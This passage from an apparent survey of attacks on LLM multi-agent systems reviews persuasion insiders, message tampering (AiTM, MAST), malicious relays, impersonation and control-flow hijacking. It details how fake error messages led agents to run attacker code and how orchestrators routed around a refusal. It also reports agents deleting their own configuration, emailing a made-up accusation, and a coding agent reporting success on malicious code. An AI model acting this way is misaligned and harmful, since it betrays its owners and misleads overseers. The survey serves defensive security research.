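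The Byzantine figures may also include failures that the attacker did not cause. On harmless tasks with no attack, GPT-4 in Round Robin used only 31% of the tools it needed. GPT-4o judged the less clear-cut outcomes imperfectly, with an F1 score against human labels of 80% for Byzantine agents and 75% for contradicting ones. For Llama-3.1-8B in Round Robin, the paper reports that both colluders used the attacker's tool in 34% of cases but that at least one did in only 20%. The second figure cannot be lower than the first if both count the same thing.

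### Persuasion without any other power

Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that could cause harm only by persuading other agents to do it, and it failed in every test. They suggested that models at the time might resist persuasion fairly well. A year later, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained persuader could be very effective.

Ju and colleagues placed an insider, a Qwen3-4B model, among three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents debating multiple-choice exam questions. They first trained another model on transcripts of past debates to predict how the honest agents would respond to a message, and the insider practised against this simulation. In real debates, the insider drafted several arguments and sent the one that the simulation predicted would work best.

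The attack cut accuracy from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier persuasion attack cut it to 43%. An LLM monitor flagged only 13% of the debates, compared with 59% for the earlier attack. The insider had no vote, so the whole effect came from changing the honest agents' votes.

The two results are compatible. The persuader in TAMAS had a prompt but no special training, and it had to cause a harmful action. The insider only had to get agents to choose a wrong answer, and it also had past transcripts and the other agents' system prompts. A vendor whose agent has worked in a system for some time could plausibly have the transcripts.

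### How many bad agents a group can tolerate

Computer scientists studied hostile group members long before LLMs. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement when *f* of them may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different things. A group of seven agents can therefore tolerate two such members but not three.

A rough count explains the limit. Faulty agents may never reply, so an honest agent has to act after hearing from *n* − *f* agents. But the silent agents might all be honest and slow, in which case all *f* faulty agents are among those that replied. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which outnumber the faulty ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. In a group of seven, the worst case is three honest replies against two faulty ones if two agents are faulty, and one against three if three are faulty.

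*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which uses voting to make LLM systems more reliable, requires only 2*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so seven agents could tolerate three faulty ones. This lower requirement depends on errors not being adversarial, which is no longer true when an agent is manipulated.

Even the stricter bound guarantees only that the honest members agree, and they can agree on something false. This matters more for LLMs than for conventional software because honest agents often make the same mistakes. Suppose a group of seven has one hostile agent, and three honest agents share a misconception that leads them to the attacker's preferred answer. One hostile agent is well within the bound, but the wrong answer wins with four of the seven votes.

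*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. Suppose each of *N* agents is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is. The variance of the share of agents that are right is:

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the agents err independently, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. When ρ is 0.5, the result from seven agents varies as much as it would from 1.75 independent ones.

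Measured correlations between models' errors are high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Using different models may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same errors if they shared a developer or base architecture, but also if they were individually more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models used as judges and found that those from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider.

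The bound also assumes that the number of faulty members stays fixed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that this number can grow as a compromise spreads, and Yang and colleagues add that some agents create new agents while they work. A claim that a system can withstand one-third hostile members means little without rules on who may join and who counts as a member. In the classical setting, an honest member follows the protocol whatever the liars send, but Ju and colleagues' insider shows that an honest LLM agent can adopt the attacker's view and argue for it.

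Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that LLM agents do better than the bound, with groups of seven often answering correctly despite six "malicious" members. In their tests of LLM agents, however, the malicious members were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, and were not trying to deceive anyone. Each task had ten questions, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones did not. Unlike a hostile agent, a weak one may abandon a wrong answer when it sees a good argument.

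*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used deliberately hostile agents. The honest agents had to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start, and none had a reason to prefer any particular number. Even without a hostile agent, Qwen3-14B groups reached a valid agreement in only 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B groups in 15.8%. Adding one hostile agent to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, well within the classical limit, sharply reduced success. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. In the invoice system, this kind of failure would leave a supplier unpaid more often than it would send money to a thief.

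### Does the attacker already own the system?

The AutoTransform and TAMAS experiments measure how well the other agents cope when one is manipulated, but they don't show that an attacker could gain the access needed to edit an agent's profile. An attacker with that access may also have little need to manipulate an agent. If one company runs every agent on one server, an intruder who can change the checker's profile can probably change the payer's too, or take the bank credentials directly. The attack matters more when a company divides access, as companies often do, because an employee who is allowed to edit prompts may have no authority to make payments.

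The objection fails for agents supplied by third parties. A system that admits outside agents gives their suppliers control of them by design, but a vendor that runs the checker controls nothing else. Laws and colleagues modelled an attacker in this position. Their malicious agent could still ruin most tasks that reached it, without reading the other agents' private messages or changing their profiles.

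Runtime compromise also avoids the objection, though the evidence is less complete. Zhu and colleagues changed agents' behaviour through ordinary input, but their attacker was the user. In Habdank's study the attacker was an outsider, but the agent in the lunar habitat worked alone, with no other agents to deceive. Laws and colleagues name prompt injection as a way to make an honest agent hostile, but they do not test that step separately from the damage the agent does afterwards. An outsider would have to compromise the agent and then use it to do damage, so the complete attack should have a lower success rate than those reported for agents that are already hostile.

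## Message corruption: altering what agents receive

In message corruption, the attacker changes the messages that pass between agents but leaves the agents themselves intact. If the reader in the invoice system sends account 17 and the checker receives 82, inspecting either agent would reveal nothing wrong, because its profile, memory and model are unchanged.

In conventional distributed systems, message tampering mainly threatens the integrity of the protocol. Hossain and colleagues point out that an attacker on an LLM system targets the meaning of messages instead, and can disguise a malicious instruction as a legitimate task. Agents usually have no cryptographic way to check that a message arrived as its sender wrote it.

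An attacker on the link between the reader and the checker could make four kinds of change:

- A replaced fact gives the checker wrong data to work on, such as account 82 in place of 17.
- An added instruction leaves the data alone but tells the checker to do something else, such as skip the comparison with the purchase order.
- An inserted error makes the work worse without aiming at a particular result. A misquoted price, for example, would make the check fail.
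- An induced refusal persuades the checker that it must not handle the invoice at all, so the supplier goes unpaid.

Replaced facts and inserted errors only have to go unnoticed, while added instructions and refusals have to persuade the checker. Most experiments change what messages contain, but an attacker can also withhold a message, delay it or resend an old one. Resending yesterday's approval, for example, could cause the same invoice to be paid twice. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence, accounts for all three attacks.

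### AutoInject: errors at a controlled rate

Huang and colleagues built AutoInject in 2024, alongside AutoTransform, to study how a team of agents copes with mistakes. AutoInject edits an agent's messages after the agent has written them, because instructing an agent through its profile to make errors cannot guarantee a specific error rate, such as errors in a fifth of its lines of code. It selects each message with probability P_m, has GPT-3.5 rewrite a share P_e of its lines or sentences to contain errors, and passes the result on. By default P_m is 1 and P_e is 0.2, so every message from the chosen agent has errors in a fifth of its lines or sentences.

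AutoInject cut performance by 12.1% in systems running on GPT-3.5 and 11.3% in systems running on GPT-4o. AutoTransform did more damage with the stronger model, but AutoInject did not, because it does not depend on how well an agent follows a faulty profile.

Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones. In coding tasks with GPT-3.5, semantic errors, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0, lowered scores more than syntax errors, which other agents or a compiler could catch. Raising the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results of three of the six systems, because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections.

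Injected errors sometimes improved a system's performance. A debate system running on GPT-3.5 judged texts up to 12.1% better when AutoInject interfered. In one coding example, AutoInject added a bug to a function that already had one. A second agent noticed the new bug and asked for a fix, and the agent that wrote the function fixed both. An intact sender can correct a corrupted message if another agent asks about it, but a manipulated sender might not. In a one-way chain like the invoice system, agents don't ask the sender about its messages.

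### Agent-in-the-Middle

Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM), which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, steers a system towards a result that the attacker has chosen. It uses an extra LLM agent outside the system, with the attacker's goal in its system prompt. This outside agent works in a loop:

1. It intercepts the messages on their way to one victim agent.
2. It judges from them how far its previous instructions have moved the system towards the goal.
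3. It writes new instructions that suit the victim's role and sends them to the victim.
4. The victim replies to the other agents as usual, and their responses become the next messages to intercept.

He and colleagues write this as

Iᵗ = A_ad(Iᵗ⁻¹, Mᵗ, G)

where A_ad is the outside agent, Iᵗ its instructions at step t, Mᵗ the messages it has just intercepted and G the goal. In their example, one agent sends a correct analysis of a question about how cells produce energy. The outside agent tells the victim that the question is risky and that it should not help.

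The attacker can change only the messages addressed to that victim, not the agents, the other links, or the system's databases and tools. It knows the task but not the topology or the models. It does not intercept the messages the victim sends, so it has to judge its progress from what other agents send to the victim.

In a chain of three agents, the second receives one message and passes its work on without replying. The attack's loop therefore has no feedback to use, and the attack amounts to a single well-written instruction. He et al. varied the victim's position, the persuasiveness of the prompt and the models, but not the loop, so it is unknown how much the loop contributes in systems where agents do reply.

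### What the attack achieved with GPT-4o

He and colleagues gave the attack two goals, one targeted and one denial-of-service. On multiple-choice questions, the targeted attack had to make the system report the letter four places after the right one, such as E instead of A. On programming tasks, it had to make the system add an unrequested function that lists the files and folders in the computer's user directory. The denial-of-service attack had to make the system refuse the task.

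The table shows success rates in AutoGen, with GPT-4o running both the attacker and the system's agents. The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the programming tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets. The victim was the second agent in the chain, the complete graph and the random group. In the tree, it was one of the four lowest-level agents.

| Goal and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
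|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Targeted, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Targeted, HumanEval | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Targeted, MBPP | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, physics | 90.1% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 70.8% |
| Refusal, HumanEval | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| Refusal, MBPP | 85.9% | 74.1% | 87.8% | 65.8% |

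Topology mattered most when the attack was easy to spot. A multiple-choice answer of E looks wrong when the options stop at D, and agents that discuss the question can object. In the chain topology, the last agent has only the victim's message to rely on. An extra function is harder to notice because the program still solves the original problem, and a refusal is easy to justify in any topology.

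In the targeted biology and physics tests, the attack lets the agents find the right answer and changes only how they report it, so the results do not measure how often a false fact survives. In the most persuasive version of the prompt, the outside agent first agrees with the correct answer and then presents the new letter as a required extra step. Account 82 in the invoice system would instead be a false fact, and the system's checker cannot detect the error.

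In the tree, intercepting messages to a parent instead of one of its children raised targeted success on biology from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete graph, where three agents speak in a fixed order, intercepting messages to the third speaker instead of the second raised it from 43.9% to 95.3%. Later agents have more influence on the final answer, and fewer agents can object after them.

Persuasiveness had an effect of similar size. He and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt, with increasingly authoritative roles, better arguments and firmer demands. The success rate of targeted attacks on biology rose from 19.5% to 27.1% and then 40.7% in the tree, and from 13.6% to 43.9% in the complete graph. Refusals were already common with the weakest version, at 79.8% in the tree and 74.1% in the complete graph. The main results all use the strongest version, in which the outside agent claims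 to be a product manager in the targeted attacks and a compliance officer in the refusal attacks. Role, argument and tone changed together, so their effects on the victim can't be separated.

Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable. In tests of CAMEL, a framework in which agents converse as "user" and "assistant", the targeted biology results for the tree and complete graph appear to be swapped between tables. He and colleagues also report that a stronger attacking model does better, with success in AutoGen's complete graph rising from 43.9% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 57.9% with GPT-4o. But 43.9% is also their main result for an attack run by GPT-4o.

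### MetaGPT and ChatDev

He and colleagues then ran the targeted attack on two existing systems that write software, again with GPT-4o. In MetaGPT, the unwanted function reached the final program in at least 75.7% of cases, whichever of the first four agents in the chain was the victim, and in every case on a set of larger software projects. On HumanEval and MBPP, the attack succeeded less often when they intercepted messages to the engineer, who writes the code (75.7% and 80.4%), than when they intercepted messages to the architect (98.3% and 99.2%). A plausible reason is that a demand inserted early reaches the engineer as part of the specification.

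ChatDev gave very different results. Attacks on messages to its chief executive and chief product officer never succeeded on any of the three task sets. Attacks on messages to its chief technology officer succeeded in 45.4–55.9% of cases, and attacks on messages to its programmer succeeded in 60.1–69.3%.

The difference arises because ChatDev limits what its agents may discuss. It divides the work into phases and sets a goal and a required output for each. In the phase that analyses the user's demands, for example, the agents may decide only what form the product will take. An instruction to add a function does not fit that output, so it never reaches the coding phase, in which the technology officer and the programmer take part. MetaGPT also has roles and procedures, but He and colleagues found nothing in it that monitors or corrects messages.

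The zeros apply only to code injection, however. An attacker who wanted ChatDev to build the wrong type of product might do well in the phase where code injection failed. He and colleagues also acknowledge that restricting what agents may pass on suits software projects better than it suits open discussion.

### A second team's results

In 2026, Lun and colleagues rebuilt the AiTM attack from its published description, because no official code is public, and ran it with Gemma-4-31B-it. On science and mathematics questions in AutoGen, the attack succeeded in 20.1% of cases in a chain, 57.9% in a tree and 83.7% in a complete graph. The chain was therefore the least vulnerable topology, although it had been by far the most vulnerable in the original study. In CAMEL, the chain was again the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 89.8% compared with 1.4% for the tree.

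The two studies use different models and questions, and Lun and colleagues count any wrong final answer that the manipulation caused, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the originals. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a chain is inherently the weakest arrangement.

The finding that coding systems are vulnerable replicated better. In AutoGen, the rebuilt attack inserted its function in every HumanEval and MBPP task in all four topologies. In MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in 90% of HumanEval tasks and all MBPP tasks. CAMEL was again the exception, with success rates of 16.4–59.1%, compared with the 73.1–98.5% that He and colleagues had found.

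### MAST: small changes over many rounds

AiTM's instructions are easy to notice because they are openly persuasive. In August 2025, *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* introduced an alternative called MAST (Multi-round Adaptive Stealthy Tampering), which makes slight edits to the original messages over several rounds of conversation so that the small distortions add up.

MAST starts by reading the system's task and choosing an overall goal for the attack. In each round, a planning model looks at the intercepted messages, the agents and their connections, and its own earlier steps. It then either sets a sub-goal, which specifies an agent to target and how to change the message to that agent, or decides to change nothing that round. In a physics example, MAST altered relationships between quantities in two rounds and did nothing in the third. The agents kept repeating the earlier errors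 and agreed on a wrong answer.

An ordinary model is poor at this kind of planning, so the researchers trained one using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search treats a sequence of sub-goals like a sequence of moves. At each point it follows the option s with the highest value of

v̄(s) + c √(ln N_parent / N_s)

where v̄(s) is the average estimated damage from that option, N_s is how often the search has tried it, and N_parent is how often it has visited the preceding point. The second term favours options that the search has rarely tried, and c, set to 0.6, controls how strongly. GPT-4o estimated the damage after each simulated step, which avoided playing every attack through to the end.

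The search produces pairs of sub-goals that start from the same situation, one clearly better than the other. The researchers used direct preference optimization on these pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the better sub-goal. They did this three times, with 600 tasks and about 20,000 pairs each time.

Two limits keep the edits small. Both convert text into vectors and use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The first compares the subject, predicate and object of the original message m with those of the altered message m′, and the average similarity must be at least 0.80. The second compares the messages as a whole:

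cos(w(m′), w(m)) > 0.92

where w(m) is the vector for m. If the edited message fails either test, MAST forwards the original. These limits constrain wording more than consequences. Changing two digits of an account number would probably satisfy both.

The experiments compared MAST with AiTM and AutoInject on six kinds of task in flat, chain and hierarchical systems running on Llama-3.1-70B. A separate LLM inspected every message for signs of tampering, and the stealth score reflects how well each attack evaded detection. The table gives the range across all 18 combinations of task and topology.

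| Attack | Attack success rate | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject | 16.6–36.5% | 61.7–76.9 |
| AiTM, targeted | 47.6–81.8% | 29.6–48.5 |
| AiTM, refusal | 62.2–84.6% | 12.1–31.9 |
| MAST | 71.8–95.3% | 67.5–82.6 |

MAST had the highest success rate in 16 of the 18 combinations, and its stealth scores were close to AutoInject's. Its success depended mostly on training. Without training, its success rate on MMLU fell from 80.7% to 36.3%. Removing the first similarity limit raised the MMLU success rate slightly, to 84.5%, but lowered the stealth score from 71.7 to 52.1.

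The comparison favours MAST. An attack counts as successful if its goal appears in the final output, and MAST's attacker chooses its own goal, while AiTM's is given a fixed one. The AiTM figures are averages over all three levels of persuasiveness, so they understate the strongest version of the attack. MAST's attacker also knows how the agents are connected and can choose a new target in each round. No test restricted the trained attacker to a single round, so the gain from spreading changes over several rounds was not measured.

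MAST succeeded less often against stronger agents. With GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro running the system, it succeeded in 63.1–86.3% of cases. The paper describes the drop as marginal, but on MMLU questions with the agents in a chain, the success rate fell from 81.6% with Llama to 63.7% with GPT-4o.

### Can anyone intercept the messages?

All of these experiments assume the attacker can already change messages. *MESA* (2026), a method for ranking the channels in a multi-agent system, distinguishes a channel's criticality (the harm hostile content would cause if it passed through) from its exposure (whether a given attacker could put content there). The AiTM and MAST results concern criticality.

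Exposure to message corruption may often be low. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* acknowledges that agents in frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly communicate through function calls or between processes on the same machine. Someone who can alter a function call inside a running program can probably change the agents' profiles too, and so has little reason to tamper with messages instead. Lun and colleagues also simulated interception within a single process, which tests how agents react to an altered message but not how an attacker would intercept it.

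Encryption makes messages harder to corrupt when agents run on different machines. He et al. assume that their attacker uses established eavesdropping techniques, but Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, prevents an eavesdropper from reading or changing messages between two servers. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has less access. The attacker in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) cannot access messages between agents and has to plant content where one of them will read it.

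Supporters of the interception scenario limit their claim to particular settings. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He et al., 2025) applies it to agents deployed across different servers. Lun and colleagues go further and specify the attacker, an intermediary such as a gateway or message broker that decrypts traffic as part of its normal work. TLS protects messages travelling to and from the gateway, but the gateway itself handles readable text.

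### Relays between agents and their models

A common intermediary of this kind is the relay, a service that forwards requests to language models. Developers use relays to save money or to reach models that are unavailable in their region. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay doesn't have to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack the route, as a network eavesdropper would, because the user has authorised it to read the traffic. In the paper's tests on five models, changing a single field that determined an agent's next action was enough to redirect the agent while the user's task still appeared to succeed.

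A relay sits between an agent and its model, but it can still corrupt messages from one agent to another. The checker can act on the reader's message only by including it in a request to its own model. If that request goes through a relay, the relay could change 17 to 82 on the way in or alter the checker's answer on the way out. Running all three agents inside one program does not prevent this.

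Many agents can use relays. Luo and colleagues identified 25 interactive agents and similar tools among the 60 most used applications on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Of these, 23 accept the user's own credentials or a custom address for the model. This count includes every agent that could send traffic through a relay, whether or not it does.

Some relays tamper with the messages they carry. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relay services in *Your Agent Is Mine*. According to Luo and colleagues' account of the results, nine inserted code into responses and 17 used credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.

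*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), a smaller study, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had explicitly disabled, but none did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later.

These results are compatible. Nine relays in 428 is about 2%, and at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain no code-injecting relay about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also did not choose their relays at random, and they sent only harmless, standalone requests. A malicious relay could tamper only with longer conversations, or with requests that involve credentials or a payment.

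### Message brokers

A message broker receives messages from agents and delivers each one to the right recipient. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a broker in a home-automation system they used every day. Three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and coordinated lights, switches and other devices from a desktop computer, a phone and a mini PC. They communicated through MQTT, a protocol designed for sensor readings and similar data.

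The broker accepted every hostile message the researchers tried: one with no sender, one with a false sender, a replayed command and one sent directly to a safety-critical channel. A false command could take effect in about 117 milliseconds, too fast for a person to stop it. The broker was reachable only from a private network, so an attacker would first need stolen credentials or a rogue program on one of the devices.

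Strictly speaking, these messages are forged rather than altered, since the genuine message still arrives. Someone who controlled the broker could also change or withhold real messages. Even obvious forgeries can cause trouble. In one incident, they led an agent to distrust the whole channel and refuse its operator's real commands until a human administrator confirmed the commands through a separate app.

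### Which systems are exposed

Message corruption is more or less realistic depending on who handles readable text between agents. The table assumes that senders do not sign their messages. Signatures would reveal a change even if an intermediary made it.

| Deployment | Who could alter a message | Does encrypting each connection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and model on one machine | Someone who already controls the machine | No |
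| Agents in one program, hosted model reached directly | The model's provider, or someone who controls the machine | Yes, against outsiders |
| Agents in one program, hosted model reached through a relay | The relay's operator, or an intruder there | Not against the relay |
| Agents on separate servers, connected directly | Someone on the network path, if the connection is unencrypted | Yes |
| Agents on separate servers, connected through a gateway or broker | The intermediary's operator, or an intruder there | Not against the intermediary |

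The attacker in He and colleagues' paper can reach one agent's incoming messages but knows nothing about the rest of the system. This fits the fourth row, where ordinary encryption works. Intermediaries that encryption does not stop usually have access to more of the system. Someone who controls a broker that carries all of a system's traffic can learn which agents talk to each other, pick a victim and wait for the right message, which is closer to the attacker MAST assumes. If the reader and the checker belonged to different companies and communicated through a broker, its operator could let hundreds of small invoices through unchanged and alter only the account number on a large one.

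## User instruction hijacking: replacing the user's task

Sending a company an invoice or publishing a web page can be enough for user instruction hijacking, even when the agents and the links between them are intact. Anyone can do either, whereas few attackers operate a message broker.

### Where the task changes

The substitution can happen at four points, which differ in how much of the user's request survives.

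| Variant | Do the user's words survive? | Where the substitution occurs | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered request | No, or only with additions | Before the first agent reads the request | A rogue browser extension rewrites what the clerk typed |
| False claim of authority | Yes, but another person's words carry the same weight | Where an agent decides who is speaking | A fraudster using the clerk's name orders a payment to account 82 |
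| Rival instruction in content | Yes, though later agents may never see them | Where an agent turns what it has read into instructions | The invoice contains an order to pay account 82 |
| False status report | Yes, and the goal survives too | In the plan for reaching the goal | The invoice contains a fake error message saying that the checker is offline |

The agents have nothing to compare an altered request to, so only a copy on the user's side can reveal the change. The attacker doesn't always need access to the user's computer, because users paste in text that other people wrote. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in July 2025, demonstrates several attacks, including one that hides an instruction in a link, after the # sign. The user pastes the link into an ordinary request. The demonstration's security check misses the instruction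 because it inspects only material from the web, and this text arrives in the user's own message.

### Impersonating the user

Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* describes live trials in which twenty researchers had two weeks to try to break a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to chat, email, files and a command line. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of the owner of Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier mismatch and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

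A researcher later used the same method to get Ash to email a made-up accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list. In both cases, the attacker made a new request and did not need to alter one from the owner.

Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 did better. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents disbelieved the email, but they checked by asking the Discord account that it said was compromised. An impostor would have given the same answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* points to a similar flaw in another trial, in which an agent asked for confirmation before wiping its email setup. The confirmation came from the person who had made the request, who was not the owner.

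These cases show that impersonation can work, but not how often. Several researchers tried to pass as the owner and failed before one succeeded.

Agents can also appear under false identities. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested whether orchestrators choose sub-agents by their displayed model name, tier or family. Each task had four sub-agents, one with a harmful goal. Swapping the labels that showed which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful agent's response.

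When another sub-agent contradicted that response, orchestrators still acted on it in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 48% for one system running MiniMax-M3 to 100% for one running Kimi-K2.6. However, Mao and colleagues list only 760 of 27,826 valid runs as ones in which a sub-agent kept its authority after being contradicted.

In one run with MiniMax-M3 as orchestrator, a sub-agent labeled as a top-tier model fetched a web page, followed an instruction planted there and deleted a file. The user received a normal answer about Python programming. In a matching run with true labels, the orchestrator spotted the planted instruction, but the underlying models also differed between the runs, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

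### How content becomes an instruction

Planted text can pass through one agent without affecting it and still hijack the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows this with agents protected by CaMeL, a defence that splits each agent into two models. A planning model writes the agent's steps as a program, working from the user's instruction without seeing any content that tools return. A second model processes that content but cannot call tools. Planted text therefore cannot add a step to the program.

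Three such agents, all running on GPT-5.2, were connected and asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

1. The database agent ran its query and returned the records, including the planted text. Its program was the same as it would have been without the attack.
2. The orchestrator's program summarised the records and inserted the summary into a message to the notification agent. This program was unchanged too.
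3. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction. Its planning model now saw the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

Julie still received her summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

They also prove that it is hard to avoid in systems where a parent agent gives instructions to child agents. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted content. If that agent has a child, it can include the content in the child's instructions. If it has only a parent, it can return the content to the parent, which can include it in its next instruction to the agent. The proof assumes that agents can combine their tools freely, and it shows only that some user request will expose the system. CaMeL blocked nearly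 all the attacks in their benchmark, but every attack that succeeded had crossed a boundary in this way.

### Control-flow hijacking

A false status report can redirect a system that is still trying to do what the user asked. Triedman and colleagues call the attack control-flow hijacking, and their simplest example needs only a text file:

1. The user asks the system to show what is in the file.
2. The orchestrator passes the request to a file-reading agent.
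3. The file begins with a fake security error, which says that the user can view the contents only by running the file as a program. Malicious code follows.
4. The file-reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator asks a code-execution agent to run the file.
6. The code gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The file's contents are data, but the orchestrator receives part of them as metadata. The file-reading agent cannot run the code, so the fake error leads the orchestrator to give the job to an agent that can. Ignoring all errors would be a poor remedy because much of an orchestrator's usefulness comes from responding to real ones.

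Triedman and colleagues define the attack using the system's action trace, the ordered list of actions its agents take, in which each action's output helps determine the next action. The trace is normal until an agent processes the attacker's input. From then until the end of the run, it contains actions that the attacker specified.

The attack is closer to indirect prompt injection than Triedman and colleagues suggest, because the fake error includes a direct order to run the file. Trail of Bits describes it as a variant of prompt injection that targets the flow of control between agents. That description fits the evidence better.

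### The confused deputy

The code-execution agent in this attack has permission to run programs, and the attacker does not. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a trusted party that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

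The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no rule for which to use for a particular file. A code-execution agent is in a similar position when the orchestrator asks it to run a file. The system's owner gave the agent permission to run code, but whoever wrote the file prompted this request. When the request reaches the agent, it appears to originate with the orchestrator.

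### AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three frameworks with nearly default settings. For AutoGen, they used Magentic-One, Round Robin and Selector. Selector has an orchestrator but lacks Magentic-One's separate record of the task's progress. In the main test, the user asked about a web page that told the system to download a file and open it. The researchers combined two wordings of the request with three fake errors and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per model in each system. A modified code-execution agent recorded each success instead of running the code.

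| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

The paper's main result is that malicious web pages led to code execution 45–64% of the time, averaged across models. These figures are probably too low, because the averages for this test and a separate test with local files appear to be swapped. The AutoGen rows for web pages average 67%, 70% and 77%, which are the figures the paper gives for local files.

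Three injection templates from earlier research got code to run at most 1% of the time in the settings where the researchers tested them. Other injections without a fake error might still succeed.

GPT-4o never complied when the user asked it directly to run malicious code, but the web page attack succeeded against it in 58–90% of runs. The Gemini models ran the code in about 40% of direct requests, so their results are weaker evidence of whether the attack gets around a model's safeguards.

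The 100% result came from Round Robin, which calls its agents in a fixed order. The attack could have changed only what the agents did on their turns, not which agent acted next, so rerouting cannot be the whole explanation for the attack's success.

The success rate also depended on the form of the attack. In AutoGen, a page that contained both the fake error and the code succeeded 19–22% of the time on average. A screenshot of the redirecting page, with no machine-readable text, succeeded 27–36% of the time. Reading the attack aloud in a video occasionally worked. In Crew AI with GPT-4o in every role, a version that stole personal data succeeded in 37% of runs when delivered from a local file and 27% when delivered from the web.

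### When one agent refuses

An agent's refusal protects the user only if it stops the whole run. An orchestrator may treat the refusal as a failed step and look for another way to finish the task.

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-execution agent ran it. In a Crew AI run, the orchestrator recognised that the file might be unsafe and decided to test the task on a harmless dummy file. When it found that the dummy did not meet the user's request, it went back to the original file and ran the attack.

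Warnings can also get lost between agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into its output, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the code. Triedman and colleagues describe these runs individually but do not count how often a refusal failed to stop the attack.

### Attacks that wait

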